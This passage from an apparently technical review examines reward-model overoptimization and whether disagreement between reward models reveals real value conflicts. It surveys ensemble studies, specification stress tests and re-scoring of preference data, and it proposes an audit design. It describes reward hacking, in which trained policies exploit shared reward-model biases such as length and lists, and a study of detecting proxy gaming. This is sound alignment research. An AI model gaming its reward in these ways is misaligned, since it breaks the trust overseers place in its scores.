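In the invented example, the true value rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Real optimization can go further, into overoptimization, where a higher score no longer improves the true objective or even makes it worse. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. When Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against the smaller models, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed two curves:

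best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and bigger reward models and more data gave better results. Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-shaped noise would never make the true score fall, so some of the errors must be more extreme than such noise would produce, or must grow as optimization reaches new kinds of responses.

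Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar design to test ensembles of five reward models. The five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. In one version, the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. They compared the plain average of the five scores with two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from the average.

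In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but the plain average did when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced its performance.

These results favor ensembles more than later ones do, perhaps because of the experiment's design. The model that supplied the labels also judged true quality. Apart from the deliberate mistakes, the labels were therefore correct by definition, so the reward models couldn't learn any annotator bias.

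### Twenty-five reward models for one objective

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks. They used human preferences for two of them, scoring summaries of Reddit posts and scoring helpful replies in Anthropic's data. For the third, they trained the models to judge whether one text follows from another, and used them to score how faithful a news summary is to its article. To build these models, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times, with a new seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

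The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new data of the same kind as the training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.8 points or less. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over another.

They still chose different responses. The next table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same winner.

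| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Agreement falls partly because a larger set contains more good candidates to disagree about, but the reason hardly matters for conflict detection. If two of these helpfulness models with different pretraining were relabelled as models of different objectives, they would flag 19% of random pairs. If each model then picked its highest-scoring candidate out of 32, the two picks would form a flagged pair for about 65% of prompts. None of these flags would indicate a value conflict, because both models measure helpfulness.

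The summary a reward model picks as best also scores less far above average when another model scores it. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 above the average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 above. So about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the choosing model and its pretraining. The real gain may be smaller still, since all 25 models learned from the same annotators.

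Reward models disagree more about a policy's outputs as reinforcement learning proceeds. During training on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and had pairs of reward models rank them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most with a weak KL penalty. Reward models with different pretraining agreed less than those that shared it. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecification, meaning that the preference data don't determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar text, so different models score it differently.

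There may be a second cause, which they don't discuss. If training makes all the summaries of a post similarly good, errors affect their ranking more, even if the errors stay the same size. In the invented example, two models of the same objective have a correlation of 0.5 and disagree on 33% of pairs. If the variance of the true values drops from 1 to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2 and disagreement rises to 44%. The same would happen with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model if the responses became equally helpful and equally harmless. A rising flag rate during training is therefore poor evidence that the objectives have started to conflict.

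Combining five reward models recovered some of the loss, and varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning. The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting model.

| Who selects | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
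| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimization but didn't always prevent it. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger reward model's score for the outputs from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it used five differently pretrained ones. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so its scores may understate the overoptimization. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that wasn't trained on those data, showed more of it.

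### Errors that every model shares

Optimization also amplifies the errors that all members of an ensemble share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training pushed several features of the outputs far beyond their levels in the preference data. About 8% of the helpful replies in the data contained a list, and lists were equally common in the replies annotators preferred and rejected. After training against the ensemble, or against any one of three of its five members, the share was around 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

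The five models had different pretraining, so this was the most diverse ensemble in the study. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensemble members disagree mainly on close calls among examples similar to the training data. On examples far from that data, all members may extend the same weak pattern, such as "slightly longer is better", in the same direction.

For an audit of two objectives, the more dangerous failure is when both reward models overrate the same response. When a developer optimizes the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, the two models' errors add up if they are in the same direction and cancel if they are in opposite directions. Optimization therefore favours responses that both models overrate, and comparing the models' rankings tends to miss the conflicts in those responses.

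### Summaries that are too long or too short

Tuning for quality produced summaries that were too long, but on the news task, training for factual consistency produced summaries that were too short and left out numbers. This happened because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the ensemble's members showed the same pattern.

Suppose a developer generated a long and a short summary of the same article and scored both with each reward model. The quality model would probably prefer the long one and the factuality model the short one, so their disagreement would flag the pair. Someone might conclude that quality and factuality conflict in summaries.

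Part of that conflict may be real, because each added detail is useful to the reader but could also be wrong. Much of the conflict could still be false. The doubled length goes far beyond what annotators preferred, and a summary of ordinary length with correct numbers might beat both extremes on both objectives. Lee and colleagues found a weak correlation between summary quality and faithfulness, which makes this more plausible.

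Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments show how a false conflict could arise, but they don't prove that one did. The long summaries were of Reddit posts and the short ones were of news articles, and the paper doesn't report how each task's reward model would score the other task's summaries.

### What more reward models can recover

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain theoretically why ensembles succeed in some cases and fail in others. They treat the reward models as random draws from one training process and average their scores. As the number of reward models n grows, a language model trained perfectly on the average approaches one trained on the process's expected score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n). If the expected score equals the true reward, the language model therefore approaches one trained on the true reward, but if the training process is biased, adding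 reward models only brings it closer to one trained on the biased score.

In the invented example, 50% of the score gain from optimizing against a single helpfulness model is real value. If the errors of such models correlated at 0.6, averaging an unlimited number of models would raise this share to only 63%.

The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee under strong optimization than its simple form suggests, because the gap is multiplied by a constant that depends on λ. For reward scores between −1 and 1, the paper's worst-case value for this constant is about 7 when λ is 1 and about 5 billion when λ is 0.1. Actual gaps are surely much smaller, but a guarantee that loose has no practical use. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't run experiments with ensembles, so the evidence that averaging helps still comes from studies such as Eisenstein and colleagues'.

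Good agreement with the true reward before training doesn't help much either. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study proxies that have a known correlation with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Such a proxy can be wrong by any amount on behaviour the starting model never produces. They derive a lower bound on the true improvement, which can be calculated for bell-shaped scores. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.71, which corresponds to the 75% accurate models in the example, the true reward improves by at least 0.11 standard deviations if training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If training raises it by two, the bound is −3.6. If the proxy's errors were random and harmless, the true gains would be 0.71 and 1.41. A correlation measured before training can't be used to tell which outcome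 to expect.

### Conflict ratios during training

Measured conflict also changes during training. In the GD2PO experiments, Liu and colleagues tracked the share of responses that were above their group's average on one reward and below it on another. When they trained language models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for length, conflicts appeared early and faded quickly in some models but lasted longer or peaked later in others. Adding a third reward, for correct format, raised the share of conflicting responses early in training. When the rewards were for usefulness and harmlessness, conflict was more persistent throughout training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lasting tension between the two values.

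The type of reward could explain the contrast just as well. The tool rewards are fixed rules, and by the end of training nearly every response earned the full length reward. Ties never count as conflicts, so the ratio falls once one reward no longer distinguishes between responses. Reward models for usefulness and harmlessness rarely produce ties. Even if their scores were unrelated, about half of all responses would score above average on one and below average on the other throughout training.

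Liu and colleagues also found that the average usefulness and harmlessness scores tended to rise together during training. This would be unlikely if the two goals conflicted in most choices, but it is consistent with a conflict in some of them. The same reward models supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so a shared error could have produced part of the increase in both.

### Interference without learned reward models

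*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* shows that objectives can interfere with each other even when reward models are replaced with explicit rules, which make no random errors. In its main experiment, small language models learned to solve maths problems under three rules. One checked the answer, another rewarded clarity (a marked final answer and visible steps), and the third rewarded conciseness (a response shorter than the average so far in training).

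Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% correct when trained on accuracy alone. It ended at 35.9% when trained on all three rules with equal weights, while clarity rose almost to its maximum. Accuracy fell 14 points from its peak in the combined training and 6 points in the accuracy-only training, so most of the loss came from training on the rules together.

Even a trade-off of this size may not come from the objectives alone. The same rules gave a different result on Qwen3-1.7B, where eight of the ten training methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Of the 30 main runs on these problems, 19 showed interference, and 18 of those used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Whether two objectives seem to conflict can evidently depend on how a model learns and what it could do before training.

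The study explains that a small enough training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with s, the weighted sum of all the rewards, among the model's current responses. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse. Suppose half of the answers to a problem are correct, which gives accuracy a variance of 0.25, and accuracy has a covariance of −0.1 with conciseness. If both rewards have a weight of 1, accuracy's covariance with s is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, and accuracy rises. If the weight on conciseness is 3 instead, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, and accuracy falls. Because training changes the responses, the sign of the covariance can also change during training, even if the weights and objectives stay the same.

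The covariance worked as a warning sign only some of the time. When models learned to follow detailed instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and did decline. But on the maths problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance. The law describes only one step, and the combined effect of many small steps can be impossible to predict from any single one.

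Rules are also proxies. One experiment scored news summaries by how much of a reference summary they covered, how much of their own text matched it, and how short they were. Over training, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4. The matching score, which was used to measure faithfulness, went up, while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The summaries shrank because very short ones satisfy two of the three rules, not because of random error.

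The covariances between rewards also affect how far a developer can safely optimize. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies how the correlation between component rewards shifts the point where overoptimization begins. A simplified calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows why correlation should matter. Suppose two normally distributed reward scores each have a standard deviation of 1, training maximizes their sum, and each score stops tracking its objective once its average has risen by 1.5. If the scores have a correlation of +0.5, perfect training reaches that point at a KL divergence of 1.5. If the correlation is −0.5, it does so at 4.5, because raising one score tends to lower the other. A stopping point that is safe for a helpfulness model paired with one harmlessness model could therefore be too late with a different harmlessness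 model.

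## Do conflict flags predict anything that can be checked independently?

One test of conflict flags is whether they predict something that other people can measure. If the flags were only noise, flagged pairs should behave like any others. Researchers have compared flags, or similar kinds of disagreement, with training results, a company's written rules and existing preference labels. All three comparisons found a relationship, but each could have an explanation other than value conflict.

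### Training on flagged pairs

In the most direct test, Xu, Tong and colleagues trained a harmless model further on consistent or inconsistent pairs. They started from a version of Llama 3 that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training, and made it harmless using DPO on 10,000 pairs. They then trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings.

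Before this second step, they sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by reward consistency, using the harmless model for the harmlessness score and the dataset's label for the helpfulness ranking. Every inconsistent pair was a conflict flag, because the label favoured one response and the harmlessness score favoured the other.

| Model | Harmless responses | Helpfulness wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
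| Original model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| After harmlessness training | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Then trained on consistent pairs | 90.96% | 43.35% |
| Then trained on all pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Then trained on inconsistent pairs | 43.12% | 74.12% |

The evaluators were not used to produce the flags. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the models' answers to AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. GPT-4o judged how helpful the models' answers to ordinary instructions were, and was prompted to ignore any harm in them.

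The drop to 43.12% is far too large to be chance. The rise from 90.38% to 90.96% could be chance, since it amounts to three of the 520 requests in AdvBench's usual set. Training on the consistent pairs preserved the model's harmlessness but didn't measurably improve it.

#### Less training, or different training?

Xu, Tong and colleagues don't report how many pairs each subset contained. They suggest that the model trained on consistent pairs improved less in helpfulness because it had less data. Having less data may also explain why it stayed harmless, if the training barely changed it.

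A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this could matter. Training on all pairs reduced harmlessness by 0.93 points for each point of helpfulness gained. At that rate, the 7.45 points of helpfulness gained from consistent pairs would have lowered harmlessness by about 7 points, to about 83%. Only about 8 points of the 34-point harmlessness gap between training on consistent pairs and training on all pairs would then need another explanation. The rate may not be constant, but training on a random subset of the same size as the consistent pairs would have been a useful comparison.

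Training on the inconsistent pairs alone, however, did more damage than training on the full dataset, so size can't explain that result. The flags therefore contained information about how training would change the model.

That information may be more about the earlier safety training than about any conflict between values. The harmlessness score reflects whatever the safety training made more likely, and training on inconsistent pairs reverses that effect. In line with this explanation, training on these pairs lowered the harmless rate to slightly below its level before the safety training.

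A small number of unsafe examples could also have caused most of the effect. Suppose UltraFeedback contains some harmful requests where the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. Those pairs would be correctly flagged as conflicts, and training on them would teach the model to comply with requests like those in AdvBench. The other flagged pairs could all be false conflicts without changing the result much, because the experiment measures only the effect of the whole subset. One could test this by using a separate classifier to remove pairs with unsafe responses, then repeating the training with subsets of equal size.

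#### Tests with new responses

Other experiments by Xu, Tong and colleagues make some of these explanations less likely. Their full method has a language model write new responses and then builds one pair per prompt, so datasets made with and without the consistency rule should be about the same size. On prompts from HelpSteer2, the model was 84.15% harmless with the rule and 70.00% without it, and the amount of data can't explain much of that difference. But some of the gain came from making the model less helpful, as it won 62.85% of helpfulness comparisons with the rule and 69.56% without it.

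A comparison that used ArmoRM as the scorer also avoids having a model score its own training data. Two methods picked the pair with the largest gap in the average of the two scores, but only one first removed inconsistent pairs. Removing them raised the harmless rate from 94.03% to 96.34% and the helpfulness win rate from 70.06% to 77.01%. The gain in helpfulness is probably not due to chance, though the smaller gain in harmlessness could be. Flags therefore seem useful for choosing training data even when they come from a separate reward model.

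Xu, Tong and colleagues also mixed some mildly inconsistent pairs from UltraFeedback back into a consistent dataset.

| Share of inconsistent pairs added | Harmless responses | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42% | 71.13% |
| 5% | 83.07% | 71.67% |
| 10% | 82.11% | 73.04% |
| 20% | 75.00% | 74.28% |

Harmlessness falls and helpfulness rises as the share of flagged pairs grows, as one would expect if the flags marked real trade-offs. But the added flagged pairs came from the original dataset, while the method had built the other pairs partly from new responses. Consistent pairs from the original dataset might have the same effect, so a stronger test would also measure the effect of adding those.

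Together, these experiments are good evidence that flags predict how training on a large group of pairs affects a model's refusals, but much weaker evidence that any particular flagged pair contains a value conflict.

### Disagreement and written rules

Conflict flags could also be checked against a developer's written rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's model specification, a public document describing how the company's models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They reasoned that if the specification's principles contradict each other or leave a gap, models trained on it will receive mixed signals and behave differently from one another. They measured disagreement among twelve deployed assistants, not reward models, so their results apply to conflict flags only by analogy.

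The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that required a trade-off between the two values. It also wrote versions in which the user leaned toward one of them. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

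Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), which was used to score the twelve models' responses. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value, taking the larger of the two. A standard deviation of at least 1.5 counted as high, which means at least two models were 3 or more points apart.

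This measure compares how strongly different models favour one value, whereas a conflict flag compares how two objectives rank the same responses. If all twelve models gave the same answer, disagreement would be zero even in a severe conflict. Every scenario was also meant to contain a conflict, so the measure can only show whether models handle the conflict differently, not whether two values conflict.

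Some of the conflicts may come from the wording, since the request to leave out all caveats rules out the kind of answer that served both objectives in the medicine example. Asking models to choose can also make them appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were one of these two. Reward models can't give either answer, so a conflict flag can also hide indifference.

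The value labels can also be hard to interpret. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which appears to examine the same dataset, finds the questions reasonably good but notes that it can be unclear what a label such as "legal justice" covers.

#### When all five models break the rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave the full specification to three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked them to judge the responses of five OpenAI models. A response failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

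| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five responses pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most to Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' argument, because if five quite different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could follow them. Among the scenarios sampled by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share where all five responses broke the rules rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also read individual cases and found contradictions between the rules. In one case, giving the user some potentially risky information broke a safety principle, while refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

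However, disagreement might simply be higher on difficult requests, where models make more mistakes in general. The study doesn't report how often all five models failed when at least one did, but the rates calculated from the table are 4.6% for random scenarios and 6.2% for those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. With these sample sizes, that difference could be due to chance. The 4.6-fold rise in unanimous failure therefore mostly reflects a 3.4-fold rise in scenarios where at least one model failed.

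Still, if the specification always allowed some good answer, more varied responses should make it more likely that at least one passed. Unanimous failures should then have become a smaller share of all failures, but they didn't. The data therefore fit both explanations. The contradictions that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found by reading cases are better evidence of problems in the specification than the rates are.

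#### How reliable were the judges?

The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, they found problems in 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5%, and two judges agreed on about 72% of responses on average. Judges who flagged responses at random at those rates would agree on about 52%. The judges therefore got about 20 of the 48 points between chance and perfect agreement, which corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

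The measured failure rate depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the high-disagreement scenarios, all five responses failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if a single judge's objection was enough. A strict reading of one principle could also make all five responses fail together, even if the specification contained no contradiction.

One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted a response that provided it, because the response contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the same response because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues regard such disagreements as further evidence that the specification is ambiguous, which is plausible here. But the disagreements also make the judges' verdicts an imperfect standard to check against. In addition,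 o3 was one of the five models being tested.

#### Conflicts on which models agree

Because the judges also examined random scenarios, the study provides some evidence about failures that disagreement would miss. About 70,000 of 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models. If the rates in the table applied to these totals, there would be about 3,300 unanimous failures, with about 2,500 in the high-disagreement group and the remaining quarter in scenarios where the models mostly agreed. That share is a very rough estimate, and changing both rates by one standard error could move it anywhere from zero to half.

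In one such case, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing protects factual accuracy, but under the specification, models should also present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Many readers would support the refusal because the scientific evidence strongly favours vaccines. The two principles still conflict, and comparing the models' responses wouldn't have revealed that conflict.

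Compliance with the specification doesn't imply that there was no conflict either. All five responses passed in 76.1% of the random scenarios, although a language model had built each scenario around two competing values. In those cases the specification may have settled the conflict or been loose enough to accept any outcome. The study can't measure how often models agree on an answer that sacrifices one value but that the judges still accept.

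Strong disagreement can also occur where the rules are clear. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The models' scores differed widely, but every response passed. As with answers B and C in the medicine example, one response is better and there is nothing to trade off.

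### Re-scoring UltraFeedback's labels

A third comparison checks reward models against existing labels. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether UltraFeedback's labels reflect general quality or a particular choice between helpfulness and safety. It re-scored 500 random pairs and counted how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response labelled as chosen.

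| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, overall score | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, overall score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety output | 45.2% |

Only about one in 30 random scorers would land as far from 50% as the safety output did, so the result is some evidence that the safety output tends to score the rejected response higher. The study interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety.

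The three scorers are less independent than they look because two of them are parts of the same model, ArmoRM. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that ArmoRM was also trained on UltraFeedback's ratings, so its 74.6% agreement with the labels comes partly from familiar data. This may not have helped it much, because Skywork's model scored nearly as high without training on UltraFeedback. Sharing a network should normally make ArmoRM's two scores more alike, so it doesn't explain why the safety output agreed with the labels so much less often.

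#### Noise and harmless prompts

Random ranking could explain most of the gap between the overall scores and the safety output, without any value conflict. A safety output that ranked responses at random would agree with the labels on 50% of pairs, which would account for about 25 of the 29 points between ArmoRM's two figures. Fewer than 5 points would need a systematic cause.

Random rankings are plausible because many of the prompts probably have no harmful answer. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the prompts in several preference datasets and found that 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts seek information, though some of those might still be dangerous. ArmoRM's safety output was trained on labels that marked responses as safe or unsafe, and such labels don't show how to rank two safe answers. Its developers say that safety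 is less relevant for maths problems, and they built the model to weight its objectives differently for different prompts.

Label noise is also common. Djuhera and colleagues found that another reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three similar datasets. They attribute this partly to nearly identical responses. The 73.0% and 74.6% from the two overall scores are therefore typical.

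Random label errors pull measured agreement toward 50%, not below it, so they would make a real reversal look smaller. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the measured agreement of 45.2% would correspond to 42% agreement with correct labels.

The reversal could also be confined to a small part of the dataset. If the safety output ranked 90.4% of the pairs at random and preferred the rejected response in the other 9.6%, the result would be 45.2%. So UltraFeedback could contain a strong conflict between helpfulness and safety in about one pair in ten and none in the rest. A weaker reversal across a larger group of pairs would also give 45.2%, so we can't estimate the number of conflicts from that figure.

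#### Style

Style could also cause the reversal, if longer answers tend to score higher on UltraFeedback's labels and lower on the safety output. A small effect would be enough, because 45.2% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only −0.15 for normally distributed scores.

The correlations with length that Singhal and colleagues found for helpfulness and harmlessness models would alone produce 43% to 45% agreement. Length could therefore account for the whole difference from 50% if it affected these scorers in the same way. But it may affect them differently, since most of ArmoRM's outputs correlate strongly with verbosity. If the safety output also favours long answers, length would push agreement above 50%, and some other cause of the reversal would have to be stronger than the difference from 50% suggests.

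Comparing only responses of similar length and separating sensitive prompts from ordinary ones would both help distinguish these explanations. If the reversal were limited to sensitive prompts, the case for a value conflict would be much stronger. Style would be the more likely cause if the reversal appeared equally in recipes and maths problems. With 500 pairs, though, the sensitive group might be too small to tell.

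### Comparison with human judgement

The most direct test would be to ask people whether flagged pairs and a sample of unflagged pairs contain a value conflict. A targeted search found no study comparing reward models' conflict flags with human labels of value conflict, though one may exist. Without such a study, there is no measurement of how many flags are correct or how many conflicts they miss.

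Several studies are closely related to this question but don't test it. Tanwar and Atanasova used benchmarks that test one objective at a time, with chat and reasoning tasks measuring helpfulness and safety tasks measuring harmlessness. A model's accuracy on either group therefore doesn't show whether the two objectives conflict on a given pair of responses.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's human preference data with a committee of reward models, and found low or no agreement with the committee on more than 25% of the data. They then read examples and identified six main sources of unreliable feedback. Scoring data automatically and then reading examples would also suit a study of conflict flags well, but they used this method to look for unreliable labels rather than value conflicts.

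*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) checks directly for value conflict. It generates pairs of opposing advice and keeps only those where language models judge that the two sides genuinely conflict and neither has a rhetorical advantage. But GPT-5 served as both a writer and a checker. It may accept a conflict that people would find artificial, or overlook an answer that satisfies both sides.

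It is important for people to read the flagged pairs because disagreements often have more ordinary causes than value conflicts. If reward models disagree for the same reasons as the annotators Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, many flagged pairs would concern length or format.

Some of the data needed to compare conflict flags with human judgments already exists. *CleanRM* (2026) describes PKU-SafeRLHF as more than 30,000 dialogues with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, 19 categories of harm, and three levels of severity. Researchers could count how often the flags match pairs in which humans labeled one response more helpful and the other more harmless, using only pairs that the reward models hadn't seen in training. They could also use the severity labels to help check whether the flags identify anything beyond clearly unsafe responses.

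Even then, opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness wouldn't always mean that the values conflict, because annotators make mistakes too. The dataset also focuses on safety, so a good result on it wouldn't show how well flags work on ordinary requests. Real conflicts are probably rarer there, so a larger share of flags would be false.

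## How would a more reliable conflict audit be built?

A reliable audit needs human judgement because reward scores alone can't separate real conflicts from errors. People can't label everything, so the audit described here uses reward models to flag possible conflicts across many pairs of responses, and people to measure how often those flags are wrong. Its parts come from separate lines of research, and none of the studies below tests them on conflict flags.

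| Step | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the objectives and the level of conflict | Counting different things under one name | Discussion and a trial round of labelling |
| 2. Choose reward models with different base models and training data | Errors that the models share | Training and running several models |
| 3. Test each model on its own objective, in the domain of the audit | Wrong assumptions about accuracy and bias | About 1,000 labelled pairs per objective and domain |
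| 4. Score responses from the policy of interest | Error rates borrowed from another model's responses | Mostly computing time |
| 5. Have people label flagged and unflagged pairs | False conflicts and hidden conflicts | 800 labelled pairs in the example below |
| 6. Label some pairs more than once | Labellers' mistakes and differences of opinion | Extra labels on part of the sample |
| 7. Report rates with intervals | False precision | Very little |

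### Deciding what counts as a conflict

The definitions have to settle cases such as the refusal to discuss yogurt. Labellers also need a way to record a tie, or they will create false conflicts between equally safe responses, such as the two lentil soup recipes.

The developer also has to choose whether to look for conflicts between two given responses or in the prompt itself. For two given responses, a labeller ranks them once for each objective. For a prompt, the labeller must also look for a third response that is best on both objectives. This search takes longer, but the developer needs it to know whether the request forces a trade-off. The developer should make these choices before seeing any labels, because otherwise it would be easy to pick the definition that gives a convenient conflict rate.

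### Choosing and testing the reward models

Using different base models, different training labels and several models per objective helps, but doesn't guarantee independent errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend measuring how the models' errors correlate on the policy's own responses. In their audit of four reward models, the four together were worth about 1.5 independent models, and pairs from the same family were worth only 1.1 to 1.2. The audit included no pair from two different families, so it doesn't measure how much mixing families helps.

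The developer should test each model only on its own objective, because a harmlessness model that disagrees with helpfulness labels may still be judging harmlessness correctly. The test pairs should also come from the same domain and policy as the audit, because accuracy can change with both. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge answers from two smaller language models and measured its Youden's J (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect accuracy). On maths questions, J was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology questions, it fell to 0.18 and 0.53, which a test on maths alone would not have revealed.

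### Changing one attribute at a time

Controlled pairs can show why a reward model makes mistakes, which an accuracy figure doesn't. The two answers in each pair differ in one attribute that shouldn't matter to either objective. To test for length, an editor might pad an answer with repetition while keeping every fact and warning, and the developer would score both versions with both reward models.

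Suppose that 100 words of padding raise the helpfulness score by 0.3 on average and lower the harmlessness score by 0.2. Now take a flagged pair in which response 1 is 200 words longer, with a helpfulness margin of +0.5 and a harmlessness margin of −1.5. Length alone would account for +0.6 and −0.4. Subtracting these leaves −0.1 and −1.1, so both models now prefer response 2 and the flag disappears. (This assumes that the effect of length is the same for every response, and a helpfulness margin of −0.1 is too small to trust. The calculation gives a reason to have someone read the pair, not a verdict.)

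Any rewriting can shift a score a little, so the developer should also score a paraphrase of the same length as the original and compare the padded version with it. The developer should also test edits that ought to change the score. For example, adding the missing stomach ulcer warning to the careless ibuprofen answer should raise its harmlessness score. A reward model that ignores most of the text would pass the padding test but fail this one.

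*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) develops tests of this general kind. According to Afrin and Shihab, the latter of whom also co-wrote that paper, the tests make controlled changes to responses to separate an evaluator's sensitivity to exploitable features from improvements in content, with the aim of finding out whether a rising score reflects gaming. A conflict audit would use the same logic for a different purpose. It would have to test the models for both objectives, because the effect on conflict flags depends on how the two models' biases combine.

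Controlled pairs are easy to score, but writing them takes care. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also add a caveat or make the tone more confident, so a person should check at least a sample of the edits. The pairs also cover only the attributes that someone thought to test.

### Labelling both flagged and unflagged pairs

Return to the two reward models that are each right 75% of the time and flag 40% of 10,000 pairs. The developer draws 400 flagged and 400 unflagged pairs at random and has people label them without seeing the scores or the flags. Suppose 15.6% of the flagged pairs turn out to be real conflicts (about 62 pairs) and 6.25% of the unflagged ones (25 pairs). Each group's rate counts in proportion to the group's share of all pairs:

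rate = 0.40 × 0.156 + 0.60 × 0.0625 = 0.10

standard error = sqrt( 0.40² × 0.156 × 0.844 / 400 + 0.60² × 0.0625 × 0.9375 / 400 ) = 0.0103

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated conflict rate is 10%, give or take 2 percentage points. This calculation needs no assumption about how accurate the reward models are or whether their errors are independent. If both models share a bias that hides conflicts, labellers will still find the hidden conflicts in the unflagged sample at their true rate, provided they don't share the bias.

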